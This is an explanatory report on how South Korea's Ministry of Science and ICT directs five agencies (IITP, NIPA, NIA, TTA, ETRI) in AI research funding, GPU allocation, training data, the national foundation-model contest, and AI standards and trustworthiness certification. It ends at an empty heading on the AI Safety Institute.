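# The agencies that carry out AI policy for South Korea's Ministry of Science and ICT

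## What are the five agencies, and how does the ministry direct them?

South Korea's Ministry of Science and ICT (information and communications technology), or MSIT, is in charge of research, telecommunications and most of the government's policy on artificial intelligence (AI). It writes plans, drafts rules and negotiates its budget, but leaves most of the work that follows to specialised bodies outside the ministry. Five of them matter most for AI. The Institute of Information and Communications Technology Planning and Evaluation (IITP) funds research. The National IT Industry Promotion Agency (NIPA) supports companies. The National Information Society Agency (NIA) runs data and public-sector digital projects. The Telecommunications Technology Association (TTA) writes standards and tests products. The Electronics and Telecommunications Research Institute (ETRI) does research itself.

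Koreans tend to describe all five agencies as "under" the ministry, but the relationship differs for each. NIPA's founding law gives the minister direct supervision of the agency, whereas TTA is a membership association, and a research council stands between the ministry and ETRI.

### The ministry, the committee and the Act

By the end of September 2025, the government had raised MSIT to the level of a deputy prime minister's ministry, as the law firm Shin & Kim noted in *과기정통부, 「AI 핵심 프로젝트 TF」 발대식 개최* (2025). The minister, Bae Kyung-hoon, used to run LG's AI research institute. Under him, an AI policy office handles the country's own AI models, computing infrastructure and support for industry. Eom Yeol took charge of that office on 21 September 2026, according to Kim Dong-won's *'정책통' 엄열·'실행력' 김경만…국가 AI 컨트롤타워 실무 투톱 구축* (2026).

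Other government bodies handle some AI policy. President Lee Jae-myung's government works from a list of 123 national tasks. According to Kim Don-jeong's *AI 관련 정부지원사업 동향* (2026), MSIT is responsible for tasks 20 to 23, which cover AI infrastructure, use, technology and social benefit, while the Interior Ministry is responsible for task 24, on AI in government. A separate regulator, the Personal Information Protection Commission, oversees personal data. The Future of Privacy Forum's *South Korea's New AI Framework Act* treats alignment between the commission and MSIT as a remaining challenge.

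The president chairs the National AI Strategy Committee, which sits above the ministries. Its predecessor mostly gave advice. A presidential decree of 4 September 2025 gave the new committee power to set a national vision and long-term strategy, coordinate policies and programmes between ministries, and check whether ministries carry them out. The decree also raised the membership from 45 to 50 and the number of vice-chairs from one to three, and made the private-sector vice-chair a full-time post. Shin & Kim's *'AI 컨트롤타워' 국가인공지능전략위원회 구성 본격화* (2025) describes these changes and a new council of chief AI officers, who are mostly vice-ministers and deputy mayors.

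Kim Dong-won says, roughly, that the committee coordinates while the ministry runs programmes. But the two are closely connected. Eom's predecessor, Kim Kyung-man, went straight from the ministry's AI office to lead the committee's support staff. In February 2026 the committee and the ministry jointly issued an action plan, *대한민국 인공지능행동계획* (National AI Strategy Committee, 2026), which also serves as the country's AI master plan for 2026 to 2028. In *South Korea's AI Basic Act* (2026), Lee counts 99 tasks and 326 policy recommendations in the plan.

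Article 6 of the AI Framework Act requires the minister to draw up a master plan every three years, as Shin & Kim explained in *AI 기본법 제정안 국회 본회의 통과* (2024). The National Assembly passed the Act, South Korea's general AI law, on 26 December 2024, and it has been in force since 22 January 2026. Many writers call it the AI Basic Act, a more literal translation. "Framework" follows Korea's official translation guidelines, according to the translator's note in CSET's *Framework Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence and Establishment of Trust* (2025). The enforcement decree, a presidential decree, fills in details that the Act leaves open.

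Lawmakers amended the Act before it took effect. The changes to the committee took effect on 22 January 2026, and the parts that needed further rules were due to take effect on 21 July, according to Shin & Kim's *AI 산업 육성 강화를 위한 AI기본법 시행령 개정안 입법예고* (2026).

Kim Sejin and Hodan Omaar (2025), in *통합적 접근의 명암*, describe the Act as the first law in the world to combine AI strategy, industrial promotion and regulation. So the ministry both promotes and regulates the industry, and it uses mostly the same agencies for the two jobs.

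### The five bodies

IITP was created to bring the management of ICT research programmes into one body. In 2013 the government gathered ICT research policy in one ministry, MSIT's predecessor, but five separate bodies still managed the programmes, which greatly confused the universities, institutes and firms that applied to them. A special act on ICT promotion, in force from February 2014, gave the ministry the legal basis to merge the five management functions. After talks with the finance ministry, IITP opened on 5 June 2014 as an affiliate of NIPA. This history comes from *명실상부한 국내최고 ICT R&D 전담기관 'IITP'*, an article that gives the institute's own view and presents the merger as a success.

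IITP is now an affiliate of a different body, the National Research Foundation of Korea. It has its own president and programmes but, unlike NIPA, is not a free-standing agency. It mainly plans research programmes, chooses projects and evaluates the results, and it also pays for the training of specialists. Digital research and development took 74 per cent of its 2024 budget, according to Asia Business Daily's *IITP's 10th Anniversary Dedicated to ICT R&D*.

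NIPA is the clearest example of a statutory public agency. It was created under the *Information and Communications Technology Industry Promotion Act* (2009), whose stated purpose is to make the ICT industry more competitive. According to the ASEAN-ROK Fund's *National IT Industry Promotion Agency (NIPA)*, it opened on 24 August 2009 and took over from three older bodies: the Institute for Information Technology Advancement, the Korea Software Promotion Agency and a national institute for electronic commerce. The law has a section devoted to NIPA. In the Ministry of Science and ICT's 2024 text, Articles 26 to 28 cover the agency's establishment, projects and finances, and Article 29 covers the guidance and supervision of its work. NIPA runs support programmes for companies, which now include access to computing power for AI.

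NIA is also a public institution, with its legal basis in the framework law on "intelligent informatization". A 2020 Ministry of Science and ICT decree under that law includes an article on how the agency operates. NIA is much older than the law, having begun in 1987 as the National Computerization Agency, when the state was building its first computer networks. Today it collects and distributes data and helps public bodies plan digital projects. Its new president, Kim Hyung-chul, wants it to be the "architect" of the public sector's move to AI and to give ministries' and local governments' AI projects a sound structure, as he told Choi Ho (2026) in *김형철 한국지능정보사회진흥원(NIA)원장 "AI 강국 아키텍트 넘어 결과 격차 없는 기본사회 구현해야"*.

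Because of that ambition, NIA also works for ministries other than MSIT, which supervises it. In February and March 2026, for instance, it ran a public contest for ideas on how AI could handle citizens' complaints and requests to government. The Interior Ministry hosted the contest, according to NIA's *AI 기반 민원 서비스 혁신 시나리오 및 개발 방법 공모전 안내* (2026).

TTA, by contrast, is a membership association dating from 1988. Koala's *Telecommunications Technology Association* describes it as a private voluntary organisation, but a broadcasting and communications law provides for it and the ministry had to approve its establishment, so it is less private than that description suggests. TTA develops ICT standards and tests and certifies products. Korean companies could not run independent test laboratories at a profit, so in December 2001 the government moved two test centres, one for network equipment and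 one for software, from ETRI to TTA.

ETRI is a government-funded research institute that works on electronics, telecommunications, software and AI. It traces its origin to 1976 and hosts the AI Safety Institute. A special law governs such institutes. KITECH's *기관 관련 주요 법령* contains an older text of that law, which defines them as bodies that the government funds and whose main purpose is scientific research. Each is a separate legal person and is funded by government contributions and other income. The law also provides for a research council to support and manage the institutes. ETRI's council is the National Research Council of Science and Technology. The Ministry of Science and ICT's 2023 text of the law includes an article that guarantees the institutes autonomous management, while the article headings of NIPA's statute show nothing comparable.

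### How the ministry steers them

The minister's most direct power is appointing the presidents of NIPA and NIA. The research council chooses ETRI's president, so the ministry exerts its influence through the council. TTA's members elect their president at a general assembly. The ministry's control over IITP falls somewhere in between, because IITP's parent foundation answers to the ministry.

The ministry has more influence over the agencies through funding than through appointments. Every year it decides which programmes to propose for the budget and which agency will run them, so an agency that depends on these programmes has good reason to follow the ministry's direction. The public notices that invite applications show that the ministry owns the programmes and the agencies administer them. The minister and the president of IITP jointly issued the Ministry of Science and ICT's *2026년도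 제1차 정보통신‧방송 기술개발 및 정보통신 표준개발지원사업 신규지원 대상과제 공고* (2026), a call for research projects in fields from AI and AI chips to quantum technology and satellites. In April 2026 the minister and the heads of NIA and the Korea Data Agency jointly issued the Ministry of Science and ICT's *「독자 AI 파운데이션 모델 프로젝트」 공동활용 데이터 지원사업(1차) 공고문(재공고)* (2026), a call for AI training data.

Recipients of the money must then follow agreements and rulebooks. The ministry's research rules, collected in *정보통신･방송 연구개발사업 관련 법령 및 규정* (2019), cover how to calculate and settle project costs, handle royalties, keep results secure and deal with research misconduct. IITP administers rules of this sort, and ETRI must follow them whenever it carries out one of the projects. The ministry therefore has some control over ETRI's daily work, despite the guarantee of autonomy.

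The last two instruments are easy to confuse, and much of the AI Framework Act depends on the difference. In *designation*, the ministry formally names a body to fill a role that a law has created. In *entrustment*, the ministry transfers one of its own tasks to an outside body.

On 29 April 2026, NIA was designated as the AI Policy Center, its newest role. Article 11 of the Act provides for this centre to support AI policymaking. It has 59 staff, according to Han Jeong-ho (2026) in *AI G3 이끌 싱크탱크 첫발…NIA '인공지능정책센터' 출범*. A designation can also have an end date, which gives the government an occasion to reconsider it. The National Radio Research Agency, an arm of MSIT, has designated TTA, a private association, to help develop national standards and to serve as a secretariat for international standards work. The current term runs until 5 April 2031, according to Digital Today's *TTA extends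 ICT standards cooperation and secretariat designation validity by five years*.

In entrustment, the law gives a task to the minister, who has someone else carry it out. Article 39 of the Act, in the Ministry of Science and ICT's 2026 text, covers both entrustment and delegation, which in Korean administrative law means handing authority to another public office. Article 41 treats certain people outside the civil service as public officials for the purpose of criminal penalties. Such clauses normally cover staff who do entrusted work, so an association employee who takes a bribe while doing the ministry's work can face the same charge as a civil servant. NIPA's founding law has the same pair of clauses, in Articles 47 and 49.

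In principle, the ministry can use either instrument with any of the five agencies, whatever their legal form, which is a large part of the instruments' appeal. But neither instrument covers everything the agencies do. The only basis for some of their work is a ministry decision to give them a programme, and other work has little basis beyond the agencies having done it the year before.

### Why work through agencies, and what it costs

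The usual argument for agencies is that they provide expertise and continuity, and MSIT's staffing supports it. Kim Kyung-man held three successive AI posts in the ministry from 2024 before he left for the committee in 2026. Eom Yeol took a senior AI post in 2022, moved to other work and came back to lead the office. When officials change posts this often, someone else needs to remember how earlier programmes went. The volume of work also matters. The research call of January 2026 stayed open for 40 days and covered standards and nine technical fields, from cybersecurity to broadcasting. The ministry could hire enough specialists to judge proposals across that range, but it would then be recreating IITP in-house.

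The standard objection is that responsibility becomes hard to trace. If a programme fails, the minister can blame the agency that ran it, and the agency can blame the ministry that designed it and wrote its rules. The official drafting guide *보칙 규정* tells drafters to put delegation and entrustment near the end of a statute, among procedural and supplementary matters, so a reader who wants to know who will do the work must look there first and then check the decree. Even specialists can miss an assignment. Lee's overview of 7 July 2026 still called the AI Policy Center "unaddressed" ten weeks after NIA had received the role.

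Defenders of the system can argue that an entrusted task legally remains the minister's, that the decree and ministry notices record the transfer, and that whoever does the work takes on the criminal liability attached to it. Public institutions must also publish their accounts and staffing. This is a good argument where a statute or formal transfer exists, as it does for most of NIPA's work. It is weaker for work that an agency does by habit or informal request, because there is no document to look up.

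The other drawback is overlap, which governments have repeatedly tried to reduce. On 3 September 2026 Prime Minister Han Seong-sook announced a plan to merge 109 public institutions, saying that many of them do the same work, as Ahn Young-guk reported in *공공기관 109곳 통폐합, 법무·성평등부도 세종 이전* (2026). In *네 번째 수술대 오른 공공기관…자회사까지 통째로 통합 추진* (2026), Kim Gi-rang counts this as the fourth large reform of its kind since 2008. The talks extend to the 19 agencies that manage state research programmes, which is also IITP's work, and Song Yun-seop criticised them as sudden and one-sided in *과학기술 기관 통폐합, 현장 목소리 담겨야* (2026). Many of the mergers need the National Assembly to change the law first, according to Kim Seon-min in *공공기관 통폐합, 비용 절감 목표 아냐"···12만명 인력은 어떻게 되나* (2026), so a government cannot merge a statutory agency into another on its own.

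| Body | Legal form | Origin | Main task | Ministry's main levers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IITP | Affiliate of the National Research Foundation | 2014 | Plans, funds and evaluates research | Programme budgets, research rules, parent foundation |
| NIPA | Statutory public agency | 2009 | Supports companies | Appointment of president, supervision by statute, budget |
| NIA | Statutory public agency | 1987 | Data, public-sector digital projects, AI policy support | Appointment of president, budget, designation |
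| TTA | Membership association with a basis in law | 1988 | Standards, testing and certification | Designation, entrustment, project money |
| ETRI | Government-funded research institute | 1976 | Research | Research council, government contributions, project agreements |

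## How do research money, computing power and data reach their users?

Public spending on AI now follows the National AI Strategy Committee's action plan for 2026 to 2028. Each of the plan's 326 recommendations has a deadline and a responsible ministry. MSIT leads 121 of them, and the education ministry has the next most, with 32. Of the 326 recommendations, 266 are due before the end of 2026.

### From the plan to the budget

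The annual budget pays for the tasks set in the plan. In 2026 the government budgeted 9.9 trillion won for 741 AI projects in 41 ministries and other central bodies, about three times the previous year's sum, according to Kim Don-jeong. MSIT received 5.1 trillion won of this for about 190 programmes. The biggest new item was 2.1 trillion won for computing power, mostly GPUs, the chips developers use to train and run AI models.

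Kim Don-jeong adds up the money by ministry, not by agency, but lists some programmes that IITP and NIPA manage:

| Agency | Programme | Projects | Won per project | Length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IITP | "Digital twins", or virtual copies of industrial sites | 4 | 8.8 billion | 4 years |
| IITP | Research vouchers for small and mid-sized firms | 22 | 0.8 billion | 2 years |
| IITP | Research that firms plan themselves | 14 | 0.65 billion | 2 years |
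| NIPA | AI agents, which use software tools on their own | 8 | 2.3 billion | 2 years |
| NIPA | AI platform and applications for ships | 1 | 5 billion | 4 years |

Together these five programmes come to about 85 billion won, or 4 per cent of the sum for computing power.

The ministry's AI budget will nearly double in 2027. On 2 December 2026 the National Assembly passed a budget that gives MSIT 9.4 trillion won for AI, Kim Dong-won (2026) reported in *AI에 9.4조원 쏟는 정부…업계 "국산 AI 구매·활용도 중요"*. About half, 4.6 trillion won, will pay for GPUs, data and skilled staff for a Korean model that can compete with the world's best. The ministry's September proposal included 3.85 trillion won for 10,000 next-generation Nvidia GPUs, according to Seo Hyo-bin (2026) in *과기정통부 내년 AI에 9.4조 투입…'베라루빈' 1만장 확보에 3.85조*. That purchase would cost nearly as much as all the government's AI research and development in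 2027, which Jeong Jong-o (2026) puts at 4 trillion won in *내년 정부 연구개발(R&D) 예산, 39조4000억 확정*.

Some of the people Kim Dong-won interviewed about the budget worried about who would benefit. Park Ji-hwan, who runs the AI company ThinkforBL, said that gaps in support are sometimes unavoidable when money is short, but the government must correct gaps caused by lopsided allocation. Kim Kee-eung, a professor at KAIST, feared that the race to catch up would leave too little for young researchers and fundamental technology.

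### Research: IITP and ETRI

Well before researchers apply for an IITP project, the institute's programme managers, each a specialist in one field, collect ideas from companies and universities and turn them into research topics. The ministry then seeks money for the programme in the budget. Once it has the money, the ministry and IITP publish a call, such as the 40-day call of January 2026, that sets out the topics, funding and conditions.

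Panels of outside experts score the proposals. IITP then signs an agreement with each winning team, which sets the project's goals, budget and stages. The team reports on its progress every year and accounts for its spending under the ministry's research rules. Another panel decides at the end of a stage whether the work should continue, and there is a final evaluation at the end of the project.

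The evaluation between stages can eliminate most teams. In an IITP programme for ambitious "next-generation" AI, 20 teams began and only three, including KAIST's SGVR Lab, went on to the second phase, according to the lab's *Our Lab Participates in IITP Next-Gen AI Project Meeting at KCC 2026*. Starting with many teams and dropping most of them makes sense when nobody can tell in advance which idea will work. But most teams then lose their funding partway through, so the programme's success depends heavily on how well the panel judges.

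In the third programme in the table, companies propose their own research topics, and IITP gives them much smaller sums than it gives the digital-twin teams.

ETRI competes for projects in this process. Its AI work includes Eagle, a language model designed mainly for Korean. ETRI aimed to improve Eagle's Korean, mathematics and numerical reasoning while keeping the model small. It plans to extend Eagle to other kinds of data, such as images and sound, after 2026.

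The government is abolishing a decades-old system under which its research institutes had to win projects to cover part of their researchers' salaries. The follow-up reforms are part of a five-year science plan that the government adopted in June 2026, as Lee In-hee (2026) reported in *AI 3대 강국 도약 목표…5년간 R&D 200조 투자*. The 2027 research budget includes steadier funding for the institutes' staff costs. If these changes work, ETRI will have less reason to compete for IITP's projects and more freedom to choose long-term work.

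The committee also complained in the action plan that state institutes, universities and private laboratories research more general AI separately and on a small scale. It recommended that MSIT set up a national "superintelligence" laboratory by the end of 2026. The laboratory could concentrate this research, but it would also add another body doing AI research for the state.

### Companies and computing power: NIPA

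NIPA mostly helps companies build and test AI products and find customers for them. It advertises a programme, chooses companies or groups of companies, and pays part of the cost. In the AI-agent programme, for example, participants must develop the technology and then test a service that uses it. NIPA has also supported buyers through an AI voucher scheme that began in 2020, which gave smaller firms credit to spend on AI products from approved suppliers.

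A young company without a sales record struggles to find its first customers. Ko Byeong-cheol, a computer scientist at Keimyung University, told Kim Dong-won that public bodies should buy Korean AI services instead of developing their own chatbots. The ministry already does something similar through ten projects in which companies build AI services for other parts of government, including tax advice and help with calls to the police. Four were due to open to the public in 2026 and the other six in the first half of 2027, according to Shin & Kim's *국민 체감 AI 서비스 확산을 위한 「AI 민생 10대 프로젝트」 본격 착수* (2026).

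Computing power is the scarcest resource the government hands out. In the action plan, the committee asked MSIT to obtain at least 50,000 advanced GPUs by the end of 2028. By spring 2026 the government had secured 10,000, and ministers met at the end of March and decided who would get 2,832 of them.

Shin & Kim's *국가 인공지능 혁신의 마중물, 국가 인공지능 사업 52개 과제 선정* (2026) reports that 28 ministries and other central bodies proposed 121 projects. Experts and a selection committee screened them for national importance, wider technical and social effects, and whether the state needed to lead the work. After interviews about each project and a review by a coordinating committee, the ministers approved 52 projects from 25 bodies. A self-driving project from the industry ministry received 304 GPUs, MSIT's own project on industry-specific models received 256, and a weather-forecasting model received 128.

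MSIT began handing out the GPUs in April, as each project got under way. It planned to check their use every month and take GPUs back from any project that fell behind its plan or used them for something else. While a project is delayed, companies, universities and research institutes can apply to borrow its idle GPUs for a short time.

NIPA probably handles the day-to-day administration. It manages the wider GPU programme, and in 2025 it ran the tender for cloud companies to buy and operate the chips. But Shin & Kim attribute both the distribution and the monthly checks to the ministry and mention no agency. Most likely, NIPA looks after the machines and the ministry decides who may use them.

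The monthly checks are a sensible safeguard because idle GPUs lose value quickly, but they help those outside government less. In this allocation, a start-up could get GPUs only by joining a ministry's project or borrowing idle ones. Ko wants the government to publish its criteria early and reserve a share of the GPUs for smaller firms and university laboratories.

### Training data: NIA

NIA runs AI Hub, a website where developers can download data for training AI. To build a dataset, NIA usually chooses a subject and pays a group of companies and institutions to collect, clean and label the material. It then publishes the dataset so that companies that couldn't afford to collect the data themselves can use it.

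AI Hub is one of many data sources. According to the action plan, South Korea has about 200 data platforms, with serious problems in how they work together. Formats differ, some of the data is out of date, and there is no agreed way to link the platforms. A central search service exists, but ministries are not required to connect their data to it and often have no budget to do so. Oversight is also split among four committees that handle data policy and disputes.

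To fix this, the committee asked MSIT to propose a law requiring all AI training data from government projects to go on AI Hub, unless the data is sensitive or someone has exclusive rights to it. It also wanted the same requirement in the budget rules for every project from 2027, even if the law was not ready. Compulsory sharing would reduce the risk that two ministries pay for the same dataset, but it would not by itself improve the data. The committee gave the job of raising quality standards for public data to the Interior Ministry, not to MSIT or NIA.

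The ministry plans to provide much more data. Its 2027 proposal included 800 billion won for about a trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) of high-quality training data.

### The foundation-model project

The agencies jointly support a project to build Korean foundation models, large AI models that companies can adapt to many uses. The ministry wants Korea to have its own technology for making such models. Companies lead the project's teams and build the models. NIPA arranges the computing power, NIA the data and IITP the support for recruiting researchers. The Korea Data Agency works with NIA on data that the teams share.

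The project is a contest in which the ministry supports several teams and drops some at each evaluation. Two teams are to remain at the end, with support until the end of 2027. The original goal was a model with at least 95 per cent of the performance of the best models released anywhere in the previous six months, according to Lee Na-yeon (2026) in *정부, 4.7조 '프론티어 AI' 12월 공모…내년 2월 출자 대상 뽑는다*.

Five teams started in 2025. In January 2026 the ministry dropped two of them, Naver Cloud and NC AI, though most observers had expected it to drop only one. Asia Business Daily's *Fate Determined by Originality Criteria* reported that originality, meaning how far a team had developed its model itself, was central to the decision. The ministry then announced that it would recruit an extra team and let the eliminated companies apply again. It chose Motif Technologies, a start-up.

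The August evaluation caused a bigger argument. Benchmarks, or standard tests, counted for 40 points out of 100, with 25 from an international index by the firm Artificial Analysis and 15 from NIA's own tests. Experts gave up to 35 points and users up to 25. Motif scored 47 on the international index, well ahead of Upstage (37), SK Telecom (35) and LG AI Research (31), as Seo Hyo-bin reported in *독파모 글로벌 AI 벤치마크 평가 '이변'...후발 주자 모티프 선두* (2026), but the ministry eliminated it five days later.

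At first the ministry named only the three survivors. Two days later it published the top score in each category, and on 27 August, after Motif asked for the full results and the other teams agreed, it released everything. Choi Hyo-kyung, Ahn Se-jun and Seo Hyo-bin (2026) give the scores in *과기정통부, 독파모 세부점수 공개…SKT 1위·업스테이지 순*:

| Team | Benchmarks (40) | Experts (35) | Users (25) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
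| SK Telecom | 22.2 | 29.3 | 19.1 | 70.6 |
| Upstage | 22.7 | 29.1 | 18.1 | 69.9 |
| LG AI Research | 20.6 | 29.5 | 18.9 | 69.0 |
| Motif | 24.6 | 27.1 | 14.1 | 65.8 |

Vice-minister Ryu Je-myeong said that no single category had decided the result, according to Ahn Se-jun (2026) in *'국가대표 AI' 3개팀 GPU 지원에 1200억…정부 "모델 고도화 뒷받침"*. Money Today (2026) reported that the user scores had decided it. The table supports Money Today, because without the user scores Motif would have come second, a tenth of a point behind Upstage, and LG AI Research last.

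Forty-nine of the users were AI professionals, who could award up to 15 points. The other 10 points came from 185 members of the public, whom the ministry had picked at random from about 1,400 applicants and checked for conflicts of interest. Ryu said that the public's scores did not change who was eliminated.

Critics disagreed about what had gone wrong. Kan, Wang and Patel (2026), in *Korea's Trillion-Dollar Sovereign AI Investment*, complained that the contest had eliminated the best open-source model from outside China. Others thought that the international index already counted for too much. In Seo Hyo-bin's article *독파모 3차 평가 어떻게…전문가들 "벤치마크 다변화·사용성 구체화" 제언* (2026), Lee Seung-hyun, who teaches at Gachon University, warned that if the index had more than a small weight, Korea would be spending public money to climb a foreign ranking. Lee also wanted usability to be judged by repeatable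 measurements, such as speed and running cost, instead of impressions. Another expert in the article pointed out that users may be judging the interface and the tools around a model as much as the model itself.

This last criticism is the most damaging, because the user scores decided the outcome. Ministry officials replied that they had settled the criteria after several discussions with the teams, and that no team had objected to the final version. Their reply is a better defence against a charge of unfairness than against one of poor measurement. Officials also looked into suspicions that a team had tuned its model to the tests. Artificial Analysis told them it had found no evidence of systematic memorisation, so they did not adjust the scores.

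The three remaining teams each get about 1,000 GPUs for the second half of 2026. Renting that many for six months would cost about 40 billion won per team. The current round runs until the end of January 2027, and the ministry plans to choose the final two in mid-February.

### A bigger project alongside it

By August 2026 the ministry had changed the contest's format and criteria more than once, and officials now thought that a contest among Korean companies might not produce a model that could compete abroad, as Yoo Seon-hee (2026) reported in *'국가대표 AI' 선발전, 또 바뀐다?···독파모가 드러낸 한계*. Herald Economy's *2000억 투입하고 재검토하는 '독파모'…프런티어 AI 개편 논란* (2026) put the spending up to then at 200 billion won.

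The ministry decided to keep the contest and start a much larger "frontier AI" project alongside it. The government plans to invest about 4.7 trillion won and expects private investors to contribute on a similar scale. Second Vice Minister Ryu Je-myung called it unrealistic to match the richest American companies and aimed instead for the level of China's best open models. He said companies and experts had agreed that resources should be concentrated rather than divided among teams (Ahn Se-jun, *류제명 2차관 "독파모 계속될 것⋯프론티어AI도 새롭게 추진"*, 2026).

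The two winners of the contest will not automatically join the new project, though they may get some advantage in the selection. Lee Na-yeon reported that the winners would keep their planned support until the end of 2027, but in Ahn's transcript of the same briefing, Ryu was still considering whether to support them in the same way. The ministry also intended to invite applications for the new project as soon as the budget passed, about two months before the contest ends. An expert who helped judge the contest told Lee Na-yeon that this was bound to confuse the companies.

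At the National Assembly's annual inspection of the ministry, the opposition lawmaker Park Jeong-ha asked who had decided to spend so much and demanded the records. The minister, Bae Kyung-hoon, answered on 6 October that he had proposed the project himself and discussed it with the finance authorities and the president's office. He added that some of the minutes had not been written up. Seo Hyo-bin reported the exchange in *배경훈 부총리 "4.6조 프론티어 AI, 내가 발제…청와대·재정당국과 논의"* (2026).

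On 23 October Park warned of favouritism, since one company could end up with a huge amount of public and private capital. Bae said that the ministry had originally meant to give the work to the contest's two winners. But the new project would provide more than 10,000 GPUs, against about 1,000 for each company in the contest, and officials feared accusations of favouring two firms. So they chose an open call and decided to invest the money instead of granting it, according to Seo Hyo-bin in *배경훈 "프론티어 AI, 대통령 지시 아냐…SPC 설립도 미확정"* (2026). An open call lets more companies compete, but Park's worry remains because the winner will still control most of the money. Bae also said that Park could read the draft budget request in his office, but that the finance authorities objected to handing it over.

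## Who writes AI standards and tests whether AI is safe and trustworthy?

TTA and ETRI's AI Safety Institute do most of the ministry's work on AI standards and testing. TTA writes the standards and certifies products, while the institute studies the dangers of AI and how to measure them.

### How a proposal becomes a standard

A technical standard might set out a data format, a list of requirements or a way of testing a product. TTA's standards are voluntary, and anyone may propose one. Drafts often use research by ETRI, NIA or the Korea Internet & Security Agency, according to a guide by the Asia-Pacific Telecommunity (APT), an intergovernmental body for telecommunications.

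Specialists from companies, universities and research institutes draft the standards in project groups. In October 2025, TTA had 56 of these groups under eight technical committees. It adopts the finished standards at an assembly that meets twice a year, according to *TTA Artificial Intelligence Based Technology Project Group Standardization Trends and Strategy*, by TTA staff members Lee In-song and Kim Hak-hoon.

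The main AI group has met since February 2019 and had produced 19 standards by mid-2025. Other groups had written 16 more for their own fields. For example, the health group has a standard for building collections of tissue images to train AI, and the farming and fisheries group has one for collecting pictures of diseased flatfish. TTA has also set up a group for AI security, which will cover generative AI and AI agents, according to Digital Today's *TTA sets up dedicated project group for AI security standardisation*.

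Lee and Kim consider the main group's output fragmented. Thirteen of its 19 standards describe data models or list requirements, and only six cover system designs, protocols and tests. Lee and Kim want the group to work in order, from requirements through designs and data formats to tests. The lack of tests matters most for certification, because without an agreed test two examiners can interpret the same requirement differently.

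TTA can propose one of its standards as a national standard. A committee then reviews the proposal and prepares a draft, the public comments on it, and a higher council decides. APT lists South Korea's criteria for national communications standards, which include fair competition, users' safety, benefits for disabled people and the promotion of industry. These criteria already reflect both of the ministry's aims.

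MSIT represents South Korea at the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), a United Nations agency that sets international standards. An agency of the industry ministry represents the country at the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), which develop AI standards together.

TTA has done much of South Korea's ISO and IEC work on information technology since its designation in 2016. When those bodies vote on a draft, TTA collects specialists' views and submits South Korea's comments. It has to answer the ballots to protect the country's full membership. Before a meeting, it studies other countries' proposals, prepares responses and gives each Korean delegate a task. It organised 34 delegations in 2019, according to Lee Hye-jin's *Performance Analysis of National Standards(KS) and International Standard Activities*.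 Digital Today reported that TTA helped develop 172 international standards led by South Korea in ten years.

South Korea both adopts international AI standards and helps write them. Some of the AI group's standards carry ITU numbers, including one on the functions of machine-learning systems. According to its newsletter, ETRI led more than five years of work on ISO/IEC TS 42119-2, an international overview of how to test AI systems.

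Exporters have good reason to prefer international standards. *Analysis of the Utilization Performance of Domestic ICT Standards and International Standards*, by Choi, Byun and Oh, draws on a 2024 survey of how standards work in practice. It found that TTA's own standards did well for research and development, while international ones did better for foreign markets and certification.

### The guide to trustworthy AI

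TTA's guide for AI developers turns general principles into items they can check. The government published national AI ethics standards in December 2020, and six guides for particular fields followed in 2022 and 2023. On 6 December 2023, the ministry and TTA drew on this work to establish the first Korean industry standard on trustworthy AI (Shin & Kim, *국내 최초 인공지능 신뢰성 단체표준 제정*, 2023). The standard covers a system's whole life, from planning and data collection to monitoring after release.

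The guide's general edition contains 67 items to verify, including the developer's analysis of risks at every stage of the system's life, records of where the data came from, and defences against attacks on the model. The American standards agency NIST (2024) has published a comparison that links each item to the related parts of its own risk framework. A company that already uses the guide can use this comparison to see where its work overlaps with American practice, although linked items are not necessarily equivalent.

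The ministry has given the guide a larger role under the AI Framework Act. The Act places special duties on companies that offer high-impact AI, meaning AI used in listed areas, such as hiring and medical devices, where it can seriously affect life, safety or basic rights. The ministry's *고영향 인공지능 사업자 책무 가이드라인*, a non-binding guideline on those duties, has three main references: TTA's guide, NIST's framework and the European Union's AI Act. For each duty, officials picked out the matching requirements in TTA's guide:

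| Duty | Matching requirements in TTA's guide |
|---|---|
| Manage risks | Risk plan, internal governance, explanation of what the service covers |
| Explain results | Information about data, description of the model and its outputs |
| Protect users | Test plan, defences against attacks, safe mode and fault alerts |
| Keep AI under human supervision | Safe mode and fault alerts |
| Keep documents | Traceability and a record of changes |

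The two requirements that correspond to human supervision cover little of it. One is a safe mode that limits the damage when a system fails, and the other is an alert that notifies the operator of the failure. A developer could meet both without giving anyone the authority to overrule the system, even though the ministry advises that someone must have clear authority to step in and clear criteria for doing so.

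### What a certificate covers

TTA also runs a voluntary scheme called Certification of AI Trustworthiness, or CAT. Companies have a reason to apply because, under the ministry's guideline, operators above a certain size should have either an independent internal unit or an outside body check their work, and a TTA certificate is one way to get an outside check.

CAT certificates vary in what they cover. In May 2026 TTA gave its first certificate for AI governance to Gyeonggi Province, whose governor has final responsibility for how the provincial government uses AI. Digital Today reported that TTA judged the province against ISO/IEC 38507:2022, an international standard on how organisations adopt and use AI. The certificate covers how the province manages AI, not any particular model or chatbot.

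TTA also issues other AI certificates. In February 2026, the software company Hancom received one for the "AX usability" (AX stands for AI transformation) of its assistant, which drafts and edits documents, according to The Korea Times' *Hancom's AI assistant earns TTA's AX certification*. A buyer who sees TTA's name on an AI product therefore needs to check which certificate the product has.

The telecommunications company KT, for example, announced on 8 July 2026 that its model Mideum K 2.5 Pro had received the second version of the CAT certificate. The model has 32 billion parameters (numbers set during training), and KT sells it only to organisations, for work such as customer service and office automation. An earlier model in the series, Mideum K 2.0 Base, already had a certificate. According to *KTCorporation Obtains Reliability Certification for Super-Large AI 'Mideum K 2.5 Pro'* (Yun,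 2026), this was the first time in South Korea that successive models from one series had passed. Certifying each version makes sense because retraining can change how a model behaves.

KT announced the certificate alongside test scores. Its model completed about 87 per cent of the tasks in a test of whether AI can connect to real systems and get work done. It also beat models of similar size from Alibaba and Naver on an international index. These scores measure ability, and a customer-service model could complete most of its tasks and still reveal one customer's details to another.

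In its announcement, KT said that the model passed, but not what weaknesses TTA found or what KT changed. A bank or hospital choosing a model would learn more from a short public report on the examination than from the certificate alone.

The certificate also has limited value once a customer builds something new with the model. Under the ministry's guideline, a company that uses a general-purpose model to make a tool for screening job applicants becomes the developer of a high-impact system and takes on a developer's duties. TTA's examination of the original model could not have covered the company's data, its instructions to the model or how its recruiters use the results.

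### The AI Safety Institute

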